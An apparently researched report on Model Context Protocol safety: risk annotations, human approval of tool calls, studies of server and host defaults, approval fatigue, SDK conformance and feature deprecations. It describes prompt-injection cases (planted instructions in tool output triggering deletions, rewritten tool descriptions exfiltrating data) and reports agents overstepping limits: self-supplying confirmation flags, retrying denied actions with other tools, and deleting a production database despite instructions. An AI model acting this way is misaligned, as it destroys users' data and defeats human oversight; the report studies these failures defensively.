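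The read-only hint is close to being a contract by the maintainers' own test. Its main use is to skip a confirmation, and they acknowledge that this makes sense only if the host trusts the label. The destructive hint is much safer to use because a false warning only delays the user briefly. A host could therefore accept warnings from any server, but accept assurances of safety only from servers it has good reason to trust.

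Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from a combination of tools. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the user adds another that can send the results elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. The open-world hint gives a host some help in spotting dangerous combinations, but no current hint identifies private data.

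Trofimov and Novikov think the tool interface should carry much more than hints. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection fails before confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the invoice may remain unpaid. The idempotent hint can indicate that a retry is safe, but it doesn't provide a reference number that would let the payment service recognise the second request as a repeat, or a way for the agent to check whether the first payment went through.

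The researchers want standard ways to declare such features, which they call contracts. They use the word differently from MCP's maintainers, because a declaration enforces nothing by itself. But a payment service that accepts a reference number and refuses duplicates does provide a safeguard, and a standard declaration would let any host find and use it.

### Proposals for new labels

In March 2026, MCP had five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one of them, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products. Another proposed a broad set of labels for corporate governance and user interfaces. The other three each proposed a single hint: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

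The maintainers have been reluctant to add labels that hosts might not use. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, commented on an early draft of the governance proposal that it was not clear "how a client would behave differently" with the new annotations. The maintainers suggest that developers first test a label in a field reserved for custom data, then return with evidence from real use. This works for a company that controls both the host and the server, but it is less useful for a label meant for the public, because ordinary hosts will not read a custom field they don't recognise.

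Employees of GitHub and OpenAI facilitate an interest group formed to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, put four draft proposals on the group's initial agenda. Two were the trust and governance proposals, and the other two covered checks before a tool runs and preferences about which model should use a tool. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification.

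It is also considering whether to let labels change from one call to the next. A database tool, for example, may run a harmless search on one call and delete a table on the next. Its developer currently has to choose one label for both. Marking the tool as destructive would be accurate, but a host that acted on the label would interrupt the user before every search.

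## Human approval of tool calls in MCP

Risk labels can help a host decide when to consult the user, but according to the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. The November 2024 version, Model Context Protocol (2024), includes the same recommendation. But most open-source software that calls MCP tools does not ask the user by default, and neither do most servers.

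### What the recommendation leaves open

MCP's maintainers recommend that applications show confirmation prompts, display a tool's inputs before calling it and log its use for audits. But they don't require any particular way of involving the user. A developer could claim to let users refuse calls by offering a stop button, a list of permitted tools or a prompt before each call, but only the prompt makes every call wait for the user's answer.

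Researchers disagree about how strictly MCP requires human approval. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) write in *Options, Not Clicks* that MCP requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before any tool call, which matches the lower-case "must" in the protocol's overview. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) write in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that the standard specifies no approval mechanism. Yao and colleagues treat the capitalised SHOULD as the rule and point out that nothing enforces it.

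The recommendation also does not settle whether the host or the server should ask. A server's developer who doesn't want to rely on the host can use elicitation, MCP's method for sending the user a question through the host. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describe how it works:

1. With every request, the client lists the optional features it supports. Elicitation is one of them.
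2. If the client has listed elicitation, the server can answer a tool call with a question instead of a result. If the client has not listed it, the server MUST NOT send the question.
3. The host shows the question. The user can accept, decline or cancel, which includes closing the window without choosing.
4. The client sends the call again with the user's answer, and the server decides what to do.

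The difficulty arises at step 2, when the host cannot relay the server's question. Servers MUST "handle" cases where the client fails to process a question, but a developer could do that either by refusing to run the tool or by running it anyway.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to return an error if a request needs a feature that the client has not declared. A developer who considers confirmation essential for a deletion therefore has a standard way to refuse the request if the client doesn't support it. But the protocol does not require confirmation for deletions, so a developer who considers it merely desirable can let the deletion go ahead without it.

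A gateway between clients and servers can also affect whether the question reaches the user. Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents one that advertises elicitation to a server only if the client declared it and the protocol version in use supports it. An outdated version can therefore block a question that the server and the host could both handle.

The maintainers have tightened the rules for elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information through the host application. In the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), applications SHOULD show which server is asking and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. By July 2026, both had become MUST requirements. But support for elicitation is still optional, so these requirements apply only to hosts that choose to support it, and the recommendation to confirm tool calls is still a SHOULD.

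### One deletion, several outcomes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete an old test database, and the model selects the company's customer database by mistake.

If the host asks for approval before each call, it shows the user the deletion tool and the name of the database. An attentive user notices the mistake and refuses, so the server never receives the call.

If the host neither prompts the user nor supports elicitation, a server that fails open cannot request confirmation and deletes the customer database anyway. Yao and colleagues found a server like this in the official registry. They name Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel as software that would, by default, let its deletion run without human approval.

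In the same situation, a server that fails closed refuses to delete the database. The user may be annoyed if the deletion was correct, because this host gives them no way to approve it.

| What the server does | Host prompts but cannot relay questions | Host relays questions but does not prompt | Host does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | Host asks the user | Deletes without asking | Deletes without asking |
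| Asks, but fails open | Host asks the user | Server asks the user | Deletes without asking |
| Asks, and fails closed | Host asks, but the server refuses even if the user approves | Server asks the user | Refuses |

In the first column, the server refuses a deletion that the user approved because an MCP call carries no record of the host's approval prompt. A developer can avoid this by asking the user for approval outside MCP, for example on a separate web page, which works with any host.

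### How often servers ask

In a November 2026 study, Yao and colleagues measured what servers and hosts do by default. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

The official registry linked to 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, unarchived originals written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. The researchers took the 200 with the most stars and drew another 800 at random. They read the code without running it, in four stages:

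1. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, using clues such as the word "delete" in a tool's name.
2. The researchers drew 366 flagged tools. Two language models from different companies independently judged whether each was destructive and how it obtained confirmation, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 269 destructive tools.
3. Two people checked 60 of the tools. They agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. They also agreed about destructiveness for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. The models had called the other five destructive, but the people considered them reversible or harmless.
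4. The researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories to see what the program had missed. It had failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools, so they adjusted their estimates to include such tools.

They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. The full breakdown is:

| What the server does by default | Share of destructive tools |
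|---|---|
| Neither asks nor labels the tool as destructive | 70% |
| Only labels the tool as destructive | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but runs the tool if it cannot ask | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The 90% figure is fairly robust. It stays between 87% and 91% when any one of the repositories that contained missed tools is left out. The last two figures are much less reliable, because they are based on tools from three and five repositories.

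When a model can supply the confirmation itself, it usually does so through an extra input, such as "confirm". The server won't delete anything unless this input is set to true, but the model can set it. In the researchers' tests, one model set it to true on its first attempt in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation and without consulting the user. A flag like this may make a model reconsider, but it doesn't involve a person.

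Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mentioned elicitation, and 19 of them contained a total of 168 tools that used it by default before a destructive action. If the host could not relay the question to the user, 38 of these tools refused to run, 30 ran anyway and 100 relied on a flag that the model could set. Most of the tools designed to ask the user a question could therefore run without an answer.

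### How often hosts ask

Yao and colleagues used an AI coding agent to trace 41 popular open-source projects, 25 of them host applications and 16 of them SDKs for building agents. A second agent from another company repeated the work for 20 of the projects and reached the same result every time.

| Default before an ordinary tool call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | 0 |
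| Asks unless the tool's labels mark it as safe | 1 | 0 |
| Lets a language model decide whether to ask | 1 | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 16 | 16 |

VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed are among the seven applications that ask. Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n are among the sixteen that don't. Of all 32 projects without an approval step, only six show users a server's elicitation questions by default.

Many developers appear to expect someone else to ask the user for approval. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned its confirmation step off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for Kubernetes, which manages software running on groups of computers, proceeds by default when it cannot ask the user through elicitation. SDK makers leave approval to the developers who build applications with their code, and 12 of the 16 SDKs offer either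 an approval option or a place to add one. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they can mean that nobody checks a tool's calls.

Some hosts also have a good reason not to prompt. Platforms such as n8n run automated workflows, often when nobody is at the screen. The host then has to either allow a tool call or refuse it without asking. The coding assistant Crush approves calls automatically when it runs without a user, while Codex CLI, another coding assistant, refused all the test deletions because nobody could approve them.

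The researchers also ran tests in which a tool's output contained planted instructions to delete something the user wanted to keep. They used five inexpensive models and four SDKs with default settings. One model never made the unwanted deletion. The other four made it in 479 of 960 runs, about half. More capable models may resist better, but an SDK without an approval step relies entirely on the model to resist.

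### Pairing tools with hosts

A user is protected if either the host or the server requires approval, so Yao and colleagues combined their results for hosts and servers. They paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. No approval was enforced in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications, or in 74.9% of pairs with all 41 hosts and SDKs.

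The host's default determines most of this result. Sixteen of the 25 applications have no approval step, so about 64% of pairs would run unapproved if servers did nothing. Servers that ask for approval or refuse calls lower that figure by only about three percentage points.

The result therefore also depends heavily on which applications the researchers included. When they added seven closed-source ones, among them Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. The size of the drop implies that practically all seven ask for approval by default, although the researchers relied on the makers' documentation because they could not read the code.

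Neither figure is the share of real tool calls that run without approval, because the study gives a little-used chat application the same weight as Claude Code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 79% of them used Claude Code. If that is typical, defaults protect more people than the 47.5% figure suggests. But users can turn prompts off or choose "always allow", and that figure doesn't account for either. Application developers can switch on approval in an SDK that ships without it.

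The pairs also leave out the destructive tools that the rule-based program failed to flag. Adding them raises the unapproved share across all 41 hosts and SDKs from 74.9% to 77.3%.

### What would close the gap

Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every host or every server changed its default. For the 25 applications, the results were:

| Change | Destructive pairs that run without approval | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
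|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would achieve little because so few servers have a question to relay.

Changing when hosts prompt for approval would achieve far more. If hosts followed MCP's cautious defaults and treated unlabelled tools as destructive, only tools labelled as safe would run without approval. Hosts could reduce the number of these tools by skipping the prompt only for those marked read-only, but users would then see more prompts.

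The rule would also make hosts ask about many more harmless tools. The last column covers tools that the program flagged but the coders judged harmless, and the share of these pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. That column leaves out tools that never looked risky, such as search tools, but a host would ask before using those too if they were unlabelled. In Afsar's random sample of servers, more than half of all tools had no labels. The percentages count pairs rather than prompts, so they don't show how many times a day a user would be interrupted.

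If every destructive tool failed closed, nothing would run unapproved, but servers would refuse 71% of pairs because most applications cannot relay the servers' questions to the user. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts and SDKs, the server would needlessly refuse a call that the user had approved in the host.

Elicitation would work much better if hosts and servers changed together. By the study's counting rules, every destructive call would reach a person if all hosts relayed questions and all destructive tools required an answer. But neither side has much reason to go first. A host maker who adds elicitation today gains little because few servers use it, and a server developer who requires an answer makes the tool useless in most hosts.

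Yao and colleagues suggest a new feature that would let a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then refuse a call only when nobody had been asked to approve it, which would remove the pointless refusals. The server would still have to trust the host's declaration. That is less worrying than trusting a label from an unknown server, since users choose their host and already rely on it for everything else, but a careless host maker could declare approval that users never gave.

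### A broader count of applications

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi published a much larger survey of MCP applications in July 2026. They searched GitHub for projects with at least ten stars and used a language model to pick out the applications, which left 1,723 projects. Another model read selected files from each one to see which controls it contained. The researchers checked 30 of the results by hand and found that 96.5% of the labels were right.

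Of the 1,714 applications that could be classified, 638 (37.2%) had a step that blocked a tool call until the user approved it. Many more (77.2%) had a list of permitted servers or tools, and 90.8% kept some kind of log. One in five had neither an approval step nor a list, so the model could call any connected tool.

The 37.2% is close to the share in the November study, where nine of 25 applications asked the user or let a model decide, but the two studies measured different things. Majeed and colleagues recorded whether an approval step existed anywhere in the code they examined, while Yao and colleagues recorded whether it ran by default. The desktop application 5ire, for example, counts as having an approval step in the July study and as having none by default in the November one. The share of the 1,714 applications that ask by default is therefore probably below 37.2%.

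About 69% of the projects in the July sample were assistants for end users, but the sample also includes developer tools and components for managing servers, where prompts may make less sense. Still, developers' preference for lists over prompts is informative. A user sets up a list once and isn't interrupted afterwards, but the list applies the same rule to deleting a test database and deleting the customer database if both actions use the same tool.

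### Approval fatigue

Both studies measured whether software prompts users for approval, but not whether users read the prompts. People who see too many prompts tend to approve them without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, the category that best fits MCP calls.

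Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

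Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used agents and how long they had used them. People who take more risks may come across more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that warnings make people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that better-informed users would fix the problem.

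The survey can't show how common rubber-stamping is among all developers. It relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and the researchers discarded more than half of the submissions, mostly because people had completed them too quickly.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust. Tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore learn from clicks the user never thought about.

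*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined records of actual decisions in a related task, reviewing code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. It compared each reviewer's early and later decisions and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also put less effort into comments, while submissions waited longer. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but it persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewing code takes much longer than clicking on a permission prompt, so the effect may differ in size for tool calls.

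Prompts can also fail because they give the user too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

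This weakens the case for prompting before every unlabelled tool. Users would be asked to approve nearly all destructive calls, but those requests would be mixed in with requests to approve harmless ones. A host that asks only about deletions, payments and messages would probably get more careful answers, but it needs a reliable way to recognise them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. A prompt that showed the effect of a call, such as "delete 48,000 customer records", might help in a similar way, though the survey didn't test this.

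### Sandboxes, classifiers and narrower permissions

If people can't give hundreds of prompts their full attention, hosts need other ways to prevent harm. A sandbox works equally well on the first call and the five-hundredth, and it doesn't depend on the user understanding a command. Codex combines a sandbox with approval settings and fixed rules, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). VS Code skips its usual prompt for MCP servers that run in a sandbox.

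A sandbox is less useful when the agent's job is to change something outside it. If a user connects an assistant to a remote calendar, a sandbox on the user's computer can't protect the calendar. The sandbox also can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the model made by mistake, because both use the same connection.

Other hosts let a language model decide which calls need approval. Claude Code introduced its Auto Mode partly to reduce approval fatigue. Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, replaced that program's approval prompt with an automated classifier. A classifier can take the inputs and the user's request into account, and it doesn't get tired. Li and colleagues object that a classifier's decisions are hard to audit and can vary between identical requests. In the AmPermBench benchmark, automated permission systems missed some actions the user hadn't authorised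 when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. But these objections don't show that a classifier misses more than a person who habitually clicks "allow", and it may well miss less on routine calls.

Users can also reduce prompts by choosing "always allow", but this usually applies to every use of a tool. If a user allows a file search in a sales folder, the agent may later be able to search their entire home directory without asking. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder. It then lets similar calls through and asks again when the agent tries to go further.

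On the researchers' own set of 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. Fifteen of 16 people who tried it preferred it to ordinary prompts. These results are promising, but the trial was small and run by the program's creators, and the design assumes that servers are not malicious.

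Refusing a call doesn't necessarily stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to complete the task after a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, such as opening a file that contains passwords. But if the user objected to the action itself, such as a deletion, the agent may attempt it again with a different tool.

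Limits on the agent's credentials avoid this problem. Li and colleagues cite a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups with a single request. The agent did this despite written instructions not to perform destructive operations, and no confirmation prompt appeared. If the agent's access key had not permitted deletions, the service would have refused the request whether or not anyone was watching.

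## Optional MCP features that developers skip and the specification drops

The recommendation to let users refuse tool calls is one of many MCP rules that developers can skip while their products keep working with everyone else's. Yang and colleagues counted 275 clauses in the mid-2025 specification and sorted them by strength:

| Kind of clause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional MUST | 59 | 21.5% |
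| Conditional MUST | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and other weaker wording | 138 | 50.2% |

They class everything except the unconditional requirements as optional, which comes to 78.5% of the specification.

The developer of a single server can avoid a conditional requirement by leaving out the feature it applies to, so counting these requirements as optional makes some sense in that case. It works poorly for an SDK, because an SDK serves developers of many kinds of server and most of the conditions will apply to at least one of them. A safer estimate is that about half the clauses are optional.

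### What ten official SDKs left out

Yang and colleagues checked all 275 clauses against ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language. Most clauses describe an action for a program to take under a certain condition, so the researchers' software listed the actions in each SDK's code and the conditions that trigger them. They then used a language model to judge from the relevant code whether the SDK implemented the clause. The 2,750 checks cost about $542.

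The software reported 1,270 missing implementations, or 46% of the checks. Human reviewers then examined 400 results, half flagged as missing and half passed. They judged that 14% of the flagged clauses were implemented and 13.5% of the passed ones were missing. These errors roughly cancel out in the total, but single results are less reliable. In the Python SDK, seven of the 20 flagged clauses that the reviewers checked were false alarms.

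The researchers conclude that SDK developers tend to follow mandatory clauses and often ignore optional ones. Most of the missing clauses are indeed optional, but so are most of the clauses in the specification. Dividing the missing clauses by the number of each kind gives a different picture:

| SDK | Optional clauses missing (of 216) | Mandatory clauses missing (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 29% | 31% |
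| TypeScript | 29% | 34% |
| Python | 35% | 29% |
| C# | 35% | 37% |
| Java | 38% | 41% |
| Rust | 42% | 44% |
| Kotlin | 51% | 61% |
| Ruby | 61% | 59% |
| Swift | 63% | 59% |

Together these nine SDKs lacked 42% of the optional clauses and 44% of the mandatory ones. The table leaves out PHP because the paper's totals for it are inconsistent. The share of missing clauses varied far more between SDKs than between optional and mandatory clauses, probably because some SDKs had had more time and more developers than others. The Ruby SDK, for instance, had its first release only in May 2025.

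This doesn't prove that the keywords have no effect, because the study held every SDK to every clause, including some meant for applications. For example, an SDK has no screen, so it can't show the user which server sent a question. The comparison is distorted if either the mandatory or the optional group contains more of these clauses than the other. Still, the figures don't support the idea that SDK developers would have built these features if the specification had said MUST.

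### The missing notice of changed tools

The main example in the research is a notice that a server sends to a host when the server's tools have changed. A user might connect a calendar server, read its tool descriptions and decide to trust it. A week later, the server's developer could rewrite a description to instruct the model to copy every invitation to another address. Under the mid-2025 specification, a server that has declared support for the notice SHOULD send it, and the host could then show the user the new description.

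In the TypeScript SDK, updating a tool sends the notice automatically. The Python SDK had a function for sending it, but the code that added a tool never called that function. Servers built with the Python SDK therefore sent no notice unless their developers called the function themselves. When the researchers reported this, MCP's security team agreed that the notice was "a best practice".

Automatic notices would mostly help with honest servers. A developer who wants to hide a change can withhold the notice whatever the SDK does. A host gets better protection by fetching the tool list again and comparing it with a saved copy, because this check relies less on the server's cooperation.

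The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol changed how hosts learn about new tools. A client now has to subscribe to each type of notice it wants, so a host receives none unless its developer sets up subscriptions. But servers now also state how long a tool list stays fresh, so the client can fetch it again when that time runs out.

Python SDK maintainers marked 15 of the researchers' 20 reports as ready for work. They gave their highest priority to a report about a MUST requirement. A client may send a server only access tokens issued by that server's own authorisation service, but the SDK checked only that a token existed and had not expired. The maintainers gave low priority to a report about a SHOULD, which recommends making the frequency of "pings" (empty messages that check whether the other side is still there) configurable. The July 2026 release removed pings.

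### Confirmed gaps in Python and TypeScript

*MCPGuard* describes a stricter test of the two most downloaded SDKs. The researchers compared the code with the specification, found 83 possible gaps, and examined each in its full context, running the SDK wherever they could. This ruled out 51 and confirmed 13 in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. The SDKs' developers reproduced the results.

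Most of these gaps are minor. Twenty-seven concern the form of messages, such as accepting an invalid web address where the specification requires a valid one. When the researchers sent malformed addresses to 32 public servers written in TypeScript, all 32 accepted them, so gaps in an SDK do reach the products built on it.

The other five concern behaviour, and some are closer to oversight. A server can ask the user a question by having the host show a form or open a web page, but it must not use a method that the client hasn't declared. In the researchers' example, a check looked only at whether the client supported questions at all, and not at which methods it had declared.

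The Python SDK's 13 gaps are not comparable with the 93 missing clauses in the earlier study, because *MCPGuard* covers a later SDK and specification and counts only cases where the SDK demonstrably fails to enforce a requirement. But *MCPGuard* suggests caution about any count that relies on a language model's reading of code. Of 39 violations of written rules that a model had flagged, only five held up under closer examination.

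Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official conformance tests. The tests mostly send valid messages and check a running program's responses, so they rarely reveal when an SDK would also accept an invalid message. The Ruby SDK reached version 1.0 in 2026 with what the MCP project calls a "100% conformance pass rate". Yang and colleagues had found 167 of 275 clauses missing from an earlier version. Its developers may have filled many of those gaps since, but the pass rate alone can't show that.

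### What Sampling, Roots and Logging did

When an SDK developer skips a feature, it stays in the specification and others can still build it. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers went further and deprecated three features that had been in the specification since its early versions.

Sampling let a server borrow the host's language model. For example, a calendar server might have the notes from a week of meetings but no model to summarise them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the exchange works like this:

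1. The assistant calls the server's tool for weekly summaries.
2. The server replies with a prompt that contains the notes and asks the host to run it.
3. The host SHOULD let the user read the prompt, edit it or refuse it.
4. The host chooses a model and runs the prompt.
5. The host SHOULD show the user the summary before it goes back to the server.

The server's developer needed no account with an AI company, and the host kept control of which model ran and what it saw. But the repeated approvals could become tedious. In the specification's example of Sampling with tools, a question about the weather in Paris and London requires four approvals from the user: for the prompt, the model's tool calls, the continuation and the final answer.

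Roots let a host tell a server which folders to work in, though servers were free to ignore this guidance. For instance, a coding assistant could name the user's project folder so that a server would search there and not in the user's tax records.

Logging let a server send the host structured messages about errors, warnings and other events, each with a severity level. The host could use them to show the user what the server was doing or to keep a record for auditors.

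### Why the maintainers deprecated them

Kurtis Van Gent, one of MCP's core maintainers, filed the proposal, numbered SEP-2577, in April 2026. The idea had come up at a meeting of core contributors, who thought these features offered the least adoption for their complexity. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives these reasons:

| Feature | Reasons for deprecating it | What developers should use instead |
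|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Few clients support it, and it is complicated to build | A direct connection from the server to an AI company's model |
| Roots | Few clients support it, and servers don't have to respect it | Folder names in a tool's inputs or the server's settings |
| Logging | Mature logging tools already exist | The standard error stream for local servers, or OpenTelemetry |

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does.

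Van Gent lists human approval first among the things that made Sampling hard to build, followed by choosing a model, security and tool support. He writes that a correct implementation "requires" approval, but the specification only recommends it. Dumbris (2026) makes a similar mistake in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, calling the user's control mandatory. Host makers who read the recommendation as a requirement would have had to either build a whole approval system or leave Sampling out.

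Most host developers left out Sampling, an optional MCP feature. Dumbris describes a cycle in which server developers saw how few hosts supported Sampling and so didn't build anything that needed it. Unused network features decay in much the same way.

MCP also recommends human approval for ordinary tool calls, but many host makers implemented tool calls without the approval. Developers probably treated Sampling differently because a host loses almost nothing without it, whereas a host without tool calls has little use for MCP. A burdensome control can therefore lead developers to skip a marginal feature, but when the feature is essential, they are more likely to keep it and drop the control.

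The evidence for low adoption is thin. Van Gent points to a table of which clients support which features but gives no figures. When the Model Context Protocol's maintainers adopted its deprecation policy, they acknowledged that they had no shared data on usage and would have to rely on what SDK maintainers told them. But even Dumbris, who worries about the effect on audit trails, agrees that almost nobody used Sampling.

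### What users lose

If the calendar server sends the meeting notes directly to an AI company, the prompt doesn't pass through the host. The user can't read or refuse it, and the notes may go to a company the user didn't choose. The only check left in the host is the user's approval of the original tool call, if the host requires it.

Sampling never prevented a server from calling a model directly, so developers who wanted to avoid scrutiny had no reason to use it. Removing it deprives users of a standard way for honest developers to submit their prompts for review, though few users ever had this because few hosts supported Sampling.

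Van Gent argues that deprecation makes users safer overall. Sampling lets a server send its own text to the host's model, which a malicious developer could use to plant instructions or extract data. Dumbris adds that security researchers at Palo Alto Networks documented attacks of this kind, including ones that ran up the user's bill. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Jaiswal (2026) writes that Sampling "complicated trust boundaries" because servers called back into the client's model. A server that runs its own model has access only to what the host sends with the tool call.

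This argument is persuasive about the host and the conversation it holds, but weaker about the data the server already has. A direct connection exposes that data to another company without the review that Sampling offered.

The case for deprecating Roots is easier to make. Servers may ignore the boundaries it sets, so it can't protect a user's files, and it also reveals to untrusted servers how those files are organised. A sandbox can protect them by blocking access to folders outside the boundary. Deprecating Roots might even help if it stops developers from mistaking the feature for a restriction.

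The decision to drop logging is harder to judge. Dumbris points out that log messages travelled over the same authenticated channel as the tool calls, so one stream could hold both the operations and their audit trail. *Deprecated features*, a Model Context Protocol guide for Python developers, states, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." A host can capture the error stream of a server on the user's own computer, but a remote server's records go wherever its operator sends them, and the user may never see them.

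The alternative to MCP's log messages is better for a company that runs both the host and the servers. The July 2026 release standardised the names of the fields that link records from different systems, so the company can follow one tool call from the host to the server and on to whatever the server contacts. An auditor would also have had reason to distrust the log messages, because they were each server's record of its own activity. A host can keep its own record of the calls it makes, and Majeed and colleagues found that about nine in ten MCP applications keep some kind of log.

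### Deprecated features that already work less well

According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove Sampling, Roots and Logging from the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. In May 2026, they described the deprecations as affecting only annotations, meaning the features would keep working.

That is only partly true. The same release also changed how servers contact clients, and a server can no longer start a request on its own. According to the Python guide, the old function calls for Sampling and Roots fail on connections that use the July 2026 version. Developers have to rewrite them as replies to a tool call, the format that servers now also use to ask users questions. The Model Context Protocol also removed the message that hosts used to tell servers that a user's folders had changed. Servers MUST NOT send log messages unless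 the client asks for them in that request, so a host maker who does nothing gets no log.

The redesign strengthened one protection for users. Earlier versions recommended that servers contact the user only while handling a request from the client, and the July 2026 version requires it. Every question the user sees should therefore follow from something the user or the agent started. The requirement was easy to add because the new design gives servers no ordinary way to break it.

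### Who decides

A small group controls the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. The governance document lists two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. All of them take part as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, but the governance document leaves technical decisions to the maintainers. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally houses MCP, must approve changes to the governance rules.

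Anyone can propose a change. Under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol, a proposal goes through these stages:

1. The author finds a sponsor, usually one of MCP's working groups.
2. The author builds a working prototype.
3. The core maintainers review the proposal and vote over seven days. More than half of all eight, including the lead maintainers, have to vote in favour, so five votes are enough.
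4. The author adds the final wording, and somebody writes any conformance tests the proposal needs.

Van Gent both wrote and sponsored the proposal to deprecate the three features. The rules allow core maintainers to sponsor proposals, and this one came out of a group discussion. But the process doesn't guarantee users, auditors or regulators a say. Privacy advocates at least had seats in W3C's Do Not Track group, although that group never produced a standard that websites honoured.

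The deprecation policy, which the maintainers adopted in the same release, lets them deprecate a feature if something else has replaced it, if it poses a risk they can't otherwise fix, or if too few people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. They must then wait at least twelve months before removing it, or 90 days if attackers can exploit it and no other fix exists. Previously they had no fixed procedure, and in 2025 they removed a feature one release after adding it.

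Anyone proposing to deprecate a feature must explain how developers should replace it or state that they don't need to. But the deprecation policy has no separate test for whether the replacement preserves a user's or an auditor's ability to see what is happening. A control that few developers build easily meets the adoption test for deprecation, even if the few people who rely on it need it badly.

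In May, the maintainers announced that removing any of the three features would take another proposal. But the policy lets the core maintainers remove a deprecated feature without one, so anyone who wants to keep a feature would have to submit a proposal to restore it.

### What the new conformance rule can test

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol now also require a conformance test before a proposal that changes how programs visibly behave can become final. A separate file must list every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal and either link each one to a check or explain why it has none. The maintainers wanted to keep the tests up to date with the specification, because an SDK could score 100% on outdated tests while lacking major features.

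The Model Context Protocol ranks SDKs in three tiers and requires a test score of 100% for the top tier and 80% for the middle one.

This gives SDK developers a reason to build what the tests cover, but the rule does less for oversight provisions:

| Hypothetical new rule | What happens under the conformance rule |
|---|---|
| A server MUST refuse a deletion if the client can't relay a question to the user | A test can check this, and an SDK that gets it wrong fails |
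| A server SHOULD announce that its tools have changed | A test can check this, but an SDK that gets it wrong receives only a warning |
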